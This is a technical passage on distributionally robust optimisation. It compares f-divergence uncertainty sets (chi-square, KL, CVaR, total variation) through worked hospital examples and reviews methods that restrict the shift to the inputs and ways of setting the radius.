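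The middle term rises with λ and the last one falls. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero and substituting the solution leaves the form that Duchi and Namkoong use throughout their paper:

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + c_k(ρ) × (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k*)])^(1/k*) },

with c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

The worst-case risk is a threshold plus a multiple of the k*-norm of the losses above it, so losses below the threshold have no effect.

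Hölder's inequality gives a quick check. For any η and any L in the set,

E_P[Lℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + (E_P[Lᵏ])^(1/k) × (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k*)])^(1/k*).

The divergence constraint caps the first factor at c_k(ρ). The two sides are equal when L is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊^(1/(k−1)), which gives the adversary's weights. These weights grow like the cube root of the excess loss (ℓ − η)₊ when k = 4, linearly when k = 2, and like its square when k = 1.5.

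### Chi-square: weights linear in the loss

At k = 2, the weight increases linearly with the loss above the threshold η. In the four-band hospital example with ρ = 0.5, the minimum is at η = 0.0243, which is below every band's loss. The norm of the excess losses is 0.3899 and c₂(0.5) = √2, so the worst-case risk is 0.0243 + 1.4142 × 0.3899 = 0.576, compared with a source risk of 0.30.

When every weight is positive, there is a simpler formula:

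worst-case risk = E_P[ℓ] + √(2ρ × Var_P(ℓ)).

The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The rise in risk is the source covariance of L and ℓ, which is at most the product of their standard deviations, and the chi-square constraint limits the standard deviation of L to at most √(2ρ). The losses in the example have variance 0.076, so the formula again gives 0.30 + √0.076 = 0.576.

The same argument applies to any function of the data, which makes a chi-square radius easy to interpret. Kuhn and colleagues show that the chi-square divergence is the largest squared gap between target and source averages, in units of the source variance, over all bounded functions. They leave out the factor ½, so their radius is 2ρ. At ρ = 0.5, therefore, the target average of any quantity, such as the patients' age or the model's loss, is within one source standard deviation of its source average.

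The formula fails when it would need a negative weight. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires

L = 1 + √(2ρ) × (ℓ − mean)/(standard deviation),

and this is negative at the lowest loss once √(2ρ) times the gap between the mean and the lowest loss exceeds the standard deviation. In the example this happens above ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 2 the formula gives 0.851, but the true worst case is 0.833, with no weight on bands A and B. At ρ = 4.5 the formula gives 1.13, which is more than the loss in any band.

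Beyond the point where the formula stops being exact, it is still an upper bound, though a loose one. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) shows that for bounded losses the chi-square worst-case risk closely approximates the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The worst-case risk is also easier to minimise, because it is convex in the model's parameters whenever the loss is, while the variance generally is not, even then.

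### KL: weights exponential in the loss

For KL the conjugate is f*(s) = exp(s) − 1. Minimising over η first gives η = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], and the dual reduces to

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] },

with weights

L = exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

In the example at ρ = 0.5, the minimum is at λ = 0.359 and the worst-case risk is 0.627. Raising the radius by 0.01 would add about 0.0036 to that risk. At any radius below 2.3 in this example, every weight is positive, so the KL adversary keeps some patients in every band. A radius of 2.3 is large enough for it to put all the mass on the highest loss.

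Kuhn and colleagues report a 2013 result of Hu and Hong for normally distributed source data and a loss that is linear in the data. In this case, exponential weighting produces a worst-case distribution in the KL set that is also normal, with a shifted mean and the same covariance. The worst-case risk is the source risk plus √(2ρ) standard deviations of the loss. A KL set therefore suits a population whose mean drifts while its covariance stays the same.

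For a normally distributed loss, the chi-square formula has the same right-hand side as the KL formula, but it is only an upper bound. Reaching that bound would require negative weights on sufficiently low losses, and a normal loss has no lowest value. For a standard normal loss at ρ = 0.5, the worst case is 0.94 under chi-square and 1.00 under KL.

### CVaR: a cut-off

To write the CVaR bound L ≤ 1/α as an f-divergence, let f be zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond. Its conjugate is f*(s) = s₊/α, the radius no longer matters, and the dual becomes

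CVaR = min over η of { η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α }.

The best η is the loss that a fraction α of source examples exceed. Examples with higher loss get weight 1/α, and those with lower loss get weight 0.

The bound also implies that the source contains a subpopulation of share α distributed exactly like the target, because α times the target mass of any region is at most that region's source mass.

With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the first hospital's patients consists of all of band D and half of band C. The CVaR is (0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5)/0.2 = 0.75. All patients in band C have the same loss in this example, so the adversary can pick any half of them, and the band's average weight is 2.5.

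CVaR is the Cressie–Read limit at k* = 1 only if the radius ρ grows with k. If ρ stays fixed as k grows, c_k(ρ) tends to 1 and the uncertainty set shrinks to the source distribution, so it no longer protects against covariate shift.

### Total variation: mass moved from the lowest losses to the highest

For total variation, f has slope −½ below 1 and ½ above it. Every unit of mass costs the same to move, so the adversary takes it from wherever the loss is lowest and puts it where the loss is highest. Everything in between keeps a weight of 1. For a set restricted to the source's support, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst-case risk as

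ρ × (largest loss) + (1 − ρ) × CVaR at share 1 − ρ.

At ρ = 0.2 the adversary moves half of band A to band D, which raises the risk by 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.1), from 0.30 to 0.48. The formula gives the same result, since the worst 80% of patients have an average loss of 0.35 and 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48.

The weights for the four sets are:

| Uncertainty set | A | B | C | D | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
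| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.73 | 3.54 | 0.576 |
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 4.66 | 0.627 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.750 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.480 |

These weights depend only on the age band because the example has one loss per band. A patient's loss also depends on the diagnosis, so the same formulas give joint shifts when applied to individual patients.

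### Comparing divergences at the same radius

In the table, KL gives a higher worst-case risk than chi-square, although both radii are 0.5. The worst-case risk also rises as the Cressie–Read power k falls, from 0.511 at k = 4 to 0.599 at k = 1.5 for the same radius, and KL is the limit k = 1. Duchi and Namkoong describe this as the uncertainty set growing as k falls towards 1.

This is because higher powers penalise large ratios more heavily. Putting all the mass on band D requires a ratio of 10, which gives a divergence of 2.3 under KL, 4.5 under chi-square and 83 at k = 4.

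The rule has exceptions because small ratios have the opposite effect. Emptying a cell adds 1/k times its source mass to the divergence, so it uses up twice as much of the radius under KL (k = 1) as under chi-square (k = 2). Suppose half the patients have loss 0 and the other half have loss 1. At ρ = 0.5, the chi-square adversary can put all the weight on the patients with loss 1, for a worst-case risk of 1, while the KL adversary reaches only 0.952. The sets are therefore not nested at equal radius, but they are nested at an equal cap c on (E_P[Lᵏ])^(1/k), because this quantity never falls as k rises.

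A radius of 0.5 means something different under each divergence, so equal radii are a poor basis for choosing between them. It is more informative to give each divergence the smallest radius that includes a particular target, then measure how far the worst-case risk exceeds that target's actual risk. The next table does this for the second hospital and a fourth one. A fifth of the fourth hospital's patients come from nursing homes and belong to band D, and the rest have the first hospital's age mix. Its density ratios are therefore 0.8 in bands A to C and 2.8 in band D.

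| Smallest set containing the target | Second hospital (risk 0.43) | Fourth hospital (risk 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| Cressie–Read, k = 4 | 0.430 | 0.504 |
| Chi-square | 0.438 | 0.465 |
| KL | 0.451 | 0.455 |
| Total variation, restricted | 0.480 | 0.462 |
| CVaR | 0.480 | 0.592 |

No divergence gives the tightest bound in both columns. The bound is tight when the real density ratio resembles the adversary's weights. The second hospital's ratios rise gradually from 0.5 to 2, much like the cube-root weights at k = 4. The fourth hospital's ratios jump only at the highest loss, which is more like the steep weights of KL. CVaR gives a loose bound for the fourth hospital because a set that permits a ratio of 2.8 in band D also permits it in every other band.

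### Rare groups and single examples

The differences between divergences are largest for small groups. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) shows that when an event's source probability p is very small, the highest probability it can have in the uncertainty set is approximately p × f⁻¹(ρ/p), where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f for arguments above 1. For chi-square this is about √(2ρp). For KL it shrinks much more slowly as p falls, at the rate ρ/log(1/p).

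The first column of figures gives exact values for a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the source population, and the second gives them for one training example among a million.

| Uncertainty set | Largest share for the group | Largest share for one example |
|---|---|---|
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 13% | 5% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Cressie–Read, k = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.005% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
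| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

A large figure for the group means that a rare population is protected, but the adversary upweights high-loss examples whether they come from a rare population or a data-entry error. If the figure for a single example is also large, one wrong label with a very high loss can dominate training. KL and total variation are therefore risky on data with mislabelled examples unless the loss is bounded. CVaR is the safest of the five in this respect, since no example can count for more than 1/α times its usual weight.

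### What each choice demands of the loss

A worst-case risk can be infinite even when the source risk is finite. Birrell rules this out under the general condition that E_P[f*(aℓ − b)] is finite for some a > 0 and some b. When the adversary's weights rise more steeply with the loss, f* grows faster, and the condition requires the loss to have a lighter tail.

- **Cressie–Read with k above 1** needs a finite k*-th moment. This is the second moment for chi-square and the moment of order 4/3 for k = 4.
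- **CVaR** needs only a finite mean.
- **KL** needs a finite moment generating function, meaning that E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is finite for some λ > 0.
- **Total variation, reverse KL and Cressie–Read powers between 0 and 1** need a bounded loss.

If the loss is squared error and the prediction errors are normal, E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is finite for large enough λ, so the KL worst-case risk is finite. If the errors have the heavier, exponentially decaying tails of a Laplace distribution, E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is infinite for every λ, and so is the KL worst-case risk at every positive radius. The chi-square worst-case risk is still finite because all the moments of the loss exist.

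For still heavier tails, suppose the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−β). Only moments of order below β are finite, so k* must be below β. If β = 1.5, this rules out chi-square and requires a power above 3. The tail approximation above leads to the same limit, because the worst-case probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−β/k*), and the mean is then finite only if β/k* exceeds 1.

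Software will not flag a violation of the moment condition, because any finite sample has a finite worst-case risk. The estimate keeps rising as more data arrive, because the largest few losses dominate it. Even when the moments exist, a smaller power requires more data for the same accuracy.

Lognormal losses and some Weibull losses have moments of every order but no moment generating function, so their worst case is finite under every Cressie–Read power above 1 but not under KL. *What's in a ball?* (2015) constructs divergences between KL and the Cressie–Read powers that give finite worst cases for lognormal and Weibull sources. Their uncertainty sets admit heavier-tailed targets than the Cressie–Read sets do.

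The condition applies to the loss rather than the inputs, so the modeller has some control over whether it holds. Replacing squared error with absolute error, or capping the loss, can make a previously unusable divergence usable. However, if the loss is capped, the guarantee covers only the capped loss.

### Every divergence mixes CVaRs

The adversary's weights never fall as the loss rises, so one can build them by stacking cut-offs. Take the chi-square weights at ρ = 0.5. All patients have a weight of at least 0.2745. Bands B to D, the worst 60%, have a further 0.3627. Bands C and D, the worst 30%, have another 1.0882 on top of that, and band D has a final 1.8137. Multiplying each layer by the share of patients in it gives four numbers that add up to one, and each layer contributes the CVaR of its share:

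0.2745 × 0.300 + 0.2176 × 0.433 + 0.3265 × 0.667 + 0.1814 × 1.000 = 0.576.

Duchi and Namkoong state the general result, the Kusuoka representation. Every worst-case risk of this kind is the largest average of CVaRs over some set of mixtures, and the divergence and radius determine which mixtures the set contains. It is as if the adversary drew a group size at random and then scored the model on its worst group of that size. CVaR fixes the size, while chi-square and KL spread it over a range, and KL puts more weight on very small groups when the losses have a long upper tail.

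This makes CVaR the simplest choice when there is a particular group size to protect. The other divergences don't require choosing one size, but their radius is harder to interpret. Duchi and Namkoong call it challenging to relate a radius precisely to a group size.

### Making the choice

Duchi and Namkoong give no general rule for choosing f and regard the question as open. To test the effect of the power k in a simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five inputs at ρ = 0.5, then gradually rotated the rule that generates the labels. ERM had the lowest average loss with no rotation, and k = 1.5, the smallest power they tried, had the lowest under large rotations. This supports the ordering by k, but rotating the rule changes the labels given the inputs, so the experiment cannot show which power is best for covariate shift.

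For covariate shift, the density ratio itself is a better guide. If past deployments or related sites suggest that the ratio will change gradually with the inputs, chi-square or a higher power gives a tight bound and tolerates fairly heavy tails in the loss. KL suits a ratio that rises sharply on a small high-loss group, provided that the loss has a light tail and the labels are clean. CVaR suits cases where one can specify only the smallest group size that deserves protection. It assumes nothing else about the shift, so it tends to be the most pessimistic.

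| Divergence | Shifts admitted | Adversary's weights | Tail condition on the loss | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Unbounded ratios, including every shift in the mean of a normal source if the radius is large enough | Exponential in the loss | Finite moment generating function | Drifting averages and sharp growth of a small group, with clean labels |
| Chi-square | Ratios with a finite second moment | Linear above a threshold | Finite variance | General use, or when one can state the shift in standard deviations |
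| Cressie–Read, k above 2 | Ratios with a finite k-th moment | A root of the excess loss | Finite k*-th moment, with k* below 2 | Gradual shifts with heavy-tailed losses |
| CVaR | Ratios up to 1/α | 1/α above a cut-off, zero below | Finite mean | A known minimum group size, or noisy labels |
| Total variation, restricted | Any reweighting of the source that moves a share of at most ρ | Zero for the lowest losses, one in the middle, all extra mass on the highest | Bounded | A small share of cases that may change arbitrarily, with a bounded loss such as the error rate |
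| Reverse KL, restricted | Reweightings that keep every source group | Rising steeply towards a ceiling on the loss | Bounded | Sampling error in the source frequencies |

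## Restricting the shift to the inputs

So far the adversary in the hospital example has reweighted only whole age bands. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, so that the mean losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 are error rates. An adversary that can shift the joint distribution can then upweight the 30% of patients whom the model misdiagnoses, whatever their age.

| Uncertainty set | Input-only worst case | Joint worst case |
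|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.758 |
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.784 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.480 | 0.500 |

The losses have variance 0.21, of which 0.076 is between age bands and 0.134 is within them. The chi-square formula gives an input-only bound of 0.30 + √0.076 and a joint bound of 0.30 + √0.21. The joint bound is larger because it also depends on the randomness of labels at a given age, which no change in the age mix can increase.

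Mislabelled training examples add to this randomness. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) says the high-loss points may form a "contrived" set that matches no real group. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) gives an analytical example in which the mean of a normal covariate moves by s while the distribution of the noise stays fixed. An uncertainty set that ignores this structure has to be very large to contain the target distribution, and its solution grows more conservative as s increases.

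### The worst case of the conditional risk

Let R(x) = E[ℓ | x] be the conditional risk, the model's expected loss at input x. If the density ratio depends only on x, one can average over the labels first:

E_P[L(x) ℓ] = E_P[L(x) R(x)].

The input-only adversary thus solves the earlier problem with R(x) in place of ℓ, and the dual formulas carry over. For a bounded ratio, the worst case is the CVaR of the conditional risk:

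min over η of { η + E_P[(R(x) − η)₊]/α }.

Duchi and colleagues call training against this quantity marginal distributionally robust optimisation, because only the marginal distribution of the inputs shifts. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) uses the same reduction to bound the risk of a fixed model.

The joint CVaR is never smaller than the CVaR of the conditional risk R(x) = E[ℓ | x]. For any η, (t − η)₊ is convex in t, so Jensen's inequality gives (R(x) − η)₊ ≤ E[(ℓ − η)₊ | x]. The two CVaRs are equal if the input determines the loss.

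A modeller can restrict the shift further by letting the ratio depend on only some of the inputs, such as the country where a photograph was taken. The remaining inputs are then treated like labels, so their distribution within each country must stay the same. This assumption is stronger than covariate shift and gives a tighter bound.

### A regression with a quiet minority and a noisy majority

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a line through the origin, ŷ = θx, under absolute loss. With probability 0.15, x is uniform between −1 and 0 and y is exactly −x. Otherwise, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and y is x plus standard normal noise. No single slope fits both cases well, because the best slope is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x.

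On the left, the loss at x is (1 + θ)|x|, which averages (1 + θ)/2. On the right, the error at x is normal with mean (1 − θ)x and variance 1, so its average absolute value is the mean of a folded normal distribution. The last two columns give the CVaR at α = 0.15.

| Slope θ | Left loss | Right loss | Source risk | Input-only worst case | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
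| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.89 |

These figures don't match the paper's commentary, in which the most uniform model has a slope near 0 and the ERM model has a slope of 1. For the distribution as printed, the right side has almost twice the loss of the left at a slope of 0. The two sides have equal loss at a slope of about 0.63, and the source risk is lowest at about 0.66. With unlimited data, ERM would therefore give the two groups almost equal loss.

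The input-only worst case is lowest near a slope of 0.4, because the worst 15% of inputs need not be the left group. At the ERM slope, half of these inputs are the outer half of the left side, and the rest are near 1 on the right.

The example does support the paper's main point that the joint bound is loose. At every slope in the table, the bound is at least 60% above the input-only worst case. At the ERM slope, about seven-eighths of the examples the joint adversary selects lie on the right, where the noise happened to be large. More noise on the right would raise the joint bound further without making the left group harder to predict.

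### The problem of one label per input

The conditional risk is an average over labels, but most datasets have only one label for each input. If no two inputs are identical, any set of weights on the n training examples is a function of the input. Requiring L to depend on x alone then excludes no weights, so the input-only problem on the sample is the same as the joint problem. Making the two problems differ requires some further information that links the examples.

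**Repeated labels** provide it directly. Draw n inputs, collect m labels for each, average the m losses at each input, and take the CVaR of the averages. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues bound the error by a constant times

(M/α) × √((1 + log(1/δ)) / min(m, n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is thus of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2). With m = 1 the estimate is the joint CVaR, and it approaches the input-only one as m grows.

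This takes many labels. According to the bound, the best way to use 10,000 labels is to collect 100 for each of 100 inputs, which gives an error of order 0.1. Annotators can label the same image or sentence repeatedly, but a hospital cannot observe the same patient's outcome 100 times.

**Smoothness** is the alternative. If the conditional risk changes gradually with x, nearby examples can stand in for repeated labels. Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

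E_P[(R(x) − η)₊] = max over h of E_P[h(x)(ℓ − η)],

where h takes values between 0 and 1. The best h is 1 where R(x) exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side needs only observed losses, but an unrestricted h could still single out individual examples, so the method limits how fast h can change.

They compared three classes of h in simulations based on the regression above. With 5,000 examples, increasing the number of input variables from 2 to 50 affected functions from a kernel space least, but these functions had the highest error overall. The other two classes were Hölder functions, whose change between two points is limited by a power of the distance between them. Only the Hölder class that also limits an average power of h gave reasonable results when they trained for the worst 15% and tested on the worst 5%.

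That version replaces the CVaR with the larger quantity

min over η ≥ 0 of { η + (1/α)(E_P[(R(x) − η)₊ᵖ])^(1/p) }, with p between 1 and 2.

Apart from the restriction on η, this is the Cressie–Read dual with k* = p. Setting p = 2 protects against a chi-square set of radius (1/α² − 1)/2, which contains the CVaR set and can be much larger. In the hospital example with α = 0.2, the radius is 12. The adversary can then put all the weight on band D, so the bound is 1.0 instead of 0.75. Duchi and colleagues say the gap has limited effect in their experience, but it could matter when a small group has a very high loss.

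### The smoothed objective

For p = 2, the training version of the second term, before the factor 1/α, is

min over B ≥ 0 of { √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ(Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η)₊² ] + (τ/n²) Σᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ }.

The variable Bᵢⱼ moves loss from example i to example j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. The constant τ scales this penalty and combines the assumed smoothness of the conditional risk with a tolerance that is also a lower bound on the whole expression. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the full problem is also convex.

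Suppose two examples have losses 2 and 0, with η = 0 and τ = 1. If their inputs are 0.1 apart, the expression is minimized by moving almost half the loss from the first example to the second, which leaves losses of 1.05 and 0.95 and gives a value of 1.05. If the inputs are 2 apart, the penalty for moving loss exceeds the reduction it brings, so the value stays at √2, or 1.41. A single high loss surrounded by low ones therefore has little effect on the value, while a whole region of high losses still has a large one.

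At τ = 0, moving loss between examples carries no penalty, so every example ends up with the average loss and the method reduces to ERM. As τ goes to infinity, no loss moves and the method enforces joint robustness. The input-only problem lies between these extremes, and finding it depends on choosing τ well.

The guarantee is weak when there are many inputs. If the data and losses are bounded and the slope of the conditional risk has a known limit, the excess over the best attainable bound shrinks at the rate n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)) for d inputs, compared with n^(−1/2) for joint methods. With p = 2 and ten inputs, halving this excess takes 2,048 (2¹¹) times as much data. A smaller p approximates the CVaR better but slows the rate.

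Duchi and colleagues show that the estimate understates the risk, which is the dangerous error, by at most order n^(−1/4), whatever the number of input variables. The slower rate applies only to how far the estimate may overstate the risk.

### Simulations and real data

In their main simulation, Duchi and colleagues trained with α = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs. With one or ten input variables, the smoothed method clearly beat ERM and joint training from about 500 examples. With 50 variables, it beat both once there were more than 1,000 examples. Its loss was at most 1.2 times an oracle's for every size of test group, and it outperformed joint training for values of τ spanning several orders of magnitude. However, they tuned τ on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, and few real applications have such data.

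Their word-similarity experiment also had repeated labels. Each input was a pair of words, and 13 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. The models trained on 1,989 individual ratings and were tested against the average rating. All methods had a low average error, but ERM was close to random on the hardest 5% or so of pairs. Joint training nearly halved the error on those pairs, and the input-only method reduced it further. Of the paper's experiments, this one fits the theory best, since the annotators saw only the words.

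The wine-quality experiment used linear models trained on 1,500 red wines and tested on white wines. The input-only method with α = 0.15 had a lower loss than ERM and joint training, both on all white wines and on their worst subgroups, for τ from 0.1 to 300. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, and their chemistry differs, so the guarantee does not explain this result. The smoothing may have helped by acting as a regulariser.

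The recidivism experiment used the COMPAS data to train linear classifiers to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend, with α = 0.4 and 100 random splits. For each of seven attributes, the test set was divided in two and the higher error rate was recorded.

| Attribute | ERM error (%) | Joint, p = 2 | Joint, p = 1 | Input-only, smoothness 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −1.1 |
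| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanor | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.8 |

The last three columns give percentage-point changes from ERM. Joint training made every split worse. The input-only method helped slightly on six of the seven splits, with margins of error of 0.7 to 1.1 points. The paper's text reports its largest gain as 3%, for young versus old. In these figures, however, the largest gain is 2.6 points, for "other race", and the young split, which started with the highest error, did not improve. The smoothness constant of 0.001 is also very near the ERM end of the scale. The experiment is stronger evidence against joint training than it is for the input-only method.

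### Later methods: regression and simpler adversaries

Training with the smoothed objective requires n² variables for n examples, or 100 million for 10,000 examples. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider this often too computationally demanding, and estimate the worst case only for already trained models. They let the density ratio depend on chosen attributes Z, such as age and race, and need one label per input.

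Their method regresses the model's losses on Z to estimate the conditional risk, using one part of the data. On the rest it computes the CVaR of the predicted risks, then adds the average of

weight(Z) × (observed loss − predicted risk),

where the weight is 1/α for the group with the highest predicted risk and zero for everyone else. This correction compares the regression with actual losses in the group that it flagged. The resulting estimate has an error of order n^(−1/2) even if the regression itself converges only slightly faster than n^(−1/3).

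On data from 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the worst 5% had up to six times the average loss under all four models tested. Linear regression did as well as the more complex models at every group size, which supports choosing it for its simplicity.

A satellite-image task gave a stronger test, because the estimate could be checked on later images. Four neural networks had nearly the same accuracy, 59% to 61%, on images from before 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but the worst-case estimate, which used no later data, was best for a model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, the hardest region, it reached 38% against 31% to 33%.

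Limiting an adversary's complexity can also keep it from singling out individual noisy labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* trains a second, small network to assign the weights and limits how much information those weights can carry. The limit allows a rule such as "birds photographed over water" but excludes a list of mislabelled photographs. The second network receives the label as well as the learner's features, so the method restricts the complexity of the shift without confining it to the inputs.

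| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | Satellite images, worst region | Tumour slides, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 | 32.4 | 70.6 |
| Joint CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 | 31.0 | 66.8 |
| Simple adversary | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 | 32.3 | 71.2 |
| Known groups | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 | 30.4 | 68.5 |

The first three datasets contain groups separated by a simple feature, such as the background of a bird photograph. On these datasets, the simple adversary closed much of the gap between joint CVaR and a method that is given the groups. It also outperformed joint CVaR on versions of the first two datasets with random label noise. It only matched ERM on satellite images from later years and tumour slides from new hospitals, which are closer to ordinary covariate shift.

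*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) also reports that a parametric adversary is less sensitive to label noise than one that weights examples freely. The limit on the adversary may not fully explain this, because robust accuracy fell when the adversary took extra training steps between updates of the classifier. The paper suggests that updating both at once may keep the adversary from reaching the noisy examples.

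### When labels given inputs also change

An input-only set gives no protection if the relation between inputs and labels differs at the target. The effect of such a difference depends on where the inputs fall, which Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) call gating in *Structured Credal Learning*. Suppose two doctors disagree about every patient in band D and agree about everyone else. Their disagreement affects 10% of patients at the first hospital and 20% at the second, so the change in age mix alone doubles the share of patients affected.

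Venkatesh and colleagues build their uncertainty set from a finite list of input distributions and a finite list of labellers. The worst case is one pair of input distribution and labeller, or a tie between several pairs, so training needs no radius. This suits a dataset with several known hospitals and annotators, but the set contains only mixtures of the listed pairs.

Duchi and colleagues allow for an unmeasured variable C, such as income, that affects the label and may shift along with the inputs. They assume that knowing C changes the conditional risk R(x) by at most δ, so the target risk exceeds the input-only worst case by at most δ. For the first hospital, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

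In the smoothed objective, δ adds a fixed penalty for each unit of loss moved, regardless of distance. A large δ prevents all movement, which recovers joint robustness. In a simulation with a hidden variable, larger assumed values of δ worked better as the variable's real influence grew, and ERM and joint training did worse. However, δ cannot be estimated from the data because C is unmeasured.

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, take a different approach, which they call conditional Γ-biased sampling. A person's observed attributes may affect the chance of entering the training data almost without limit. Among people with the same attributes, the label may raise or lower that chance by a factor of at most Γ. In terms of densities,

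1/Γ ≤ q(y|x)/p(y|x) ≤ Γ for every x and y.

Covariate shift is the case Γ = 1. For larger Γ, the adversary gives weight Γ to the labels with the highest losses at each input and 1/Γ to the rest. Because the weights must average to one, the share of labels with weight Γ is 1/(Γ + 1), or one third when Γ = 2.

At the first hospital, Γ = 2 raises the error rates in the first three bands from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.75, and leaves the rate in the fourth at 1.0. With the second hospital's age mix, the worst-case risk is 0.585, compared with 0.43 under pure covariate shift.

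The worst case at each input is a mixture of the conditional risk, with weight 1/Γ, and the CVaR of the loss at that input, with weight 1 − 1/Γ. Substituting the CVaR dual gives a loss that one can minimise on ordinary training data:

ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ)(ℓ − a(x))₊.

Sahoo and colleagues call this Rockafellar–Uryasev regression, after the CVaR formula of the same name. One neural network makes the predictions and another learns the threshold a(x), which replaces the single η in the joint problem.

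A predictor flexible enough to be optimal at every input is optimal for every input distribution that the source covers, so the objective contains no target input distribution. Robustness to input shift alone therefore matters for models that cannot fit the input-output relation everywhere, or that have too little data to do so. For a restricted class such as linear models, Sahoo and colleagues add importance weighting by q(x)/p(x).

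They use a small example to show why the bound should apply at each input. Let x be 1 for three-quarters of the data and 0 for the rest. The label is 10 or −10 when x = 1, and 4 or −4 when x = 0, with the positive value twice as likely in both cases. Least squares predicts 3.33 for x = 1 and 1.33 for x = 0. If positive cases may be over-represented, both predictions should move towards zero, and with Γ = 1.25 the conditional method halves them. A joint version with the same Γ lowers the prediction for x = 1 to 2.19 but leaves the prediction for x = 0 at 1.33, because the largest errors all occur at x = 1. At Γ = 1.5, the joint version predicts 1.0 for x = 1, which is lower than its prediction for x = 0.

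Both versions were tested on intensive-care records of 19,571 patients, with the training data resampled so that the distribution of lengths of stay no longer matched the original population. As Γ rose from 2 to 16, the conditional method became less accurate on the biased data and more accurate on the original population. The joint version stayed close to ERM.

A second test used a real difference between two US health surveys from 2021. Models trained on an online survey with 1.1 million responses and a response rate of 2% to 10% predicted anxiety and depression scores in a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. The telephone survey did not record the same score, so it was imputed from a related question. The conditional method had a lower target loss than the joint one at every Γ, for both linear models and neural networks. Weighting by the input density ratio helped the linear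 models and made little difference to the networks, as the theory predicts. As Γ increased, the target loss first fell and then rose.

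## Setting the size of the uncertainty set

Planners may well know that a future hospital could serve only elderly patients, or that nursing-home admissions could triple, even though few could say whether the next hospital's patient distribution lies within a chi-square divergence of 0.5 from the training distribution. Each of these shifts corresponds to a density ratio, and the divergence of that ratio is the smallest radius at which the uncertainty set includes the shift.

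### From a group's share to a radius

Suppose the target is the source restricted to a group that makes up a share p of it. The density ratio is 1/p inside the group and 0 outside, so the divergence is

D_f = p f(1/p) + (1 − p) f(0).

For KL this reduces to log(1/p). For a Cressie–Read power k, the average of Lᵏ is p × p⁻ᵏ = p^(1−k), which gives

D = (p^(1−k) − 1)/(k(k − 1)),

or (1/p − 1)/2 for chi-square.

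| Share p | KL | Chi-square | Cressie–Read, k = 4 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 4.5 | 83 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 49.5 | 83,333 | 0.99 |

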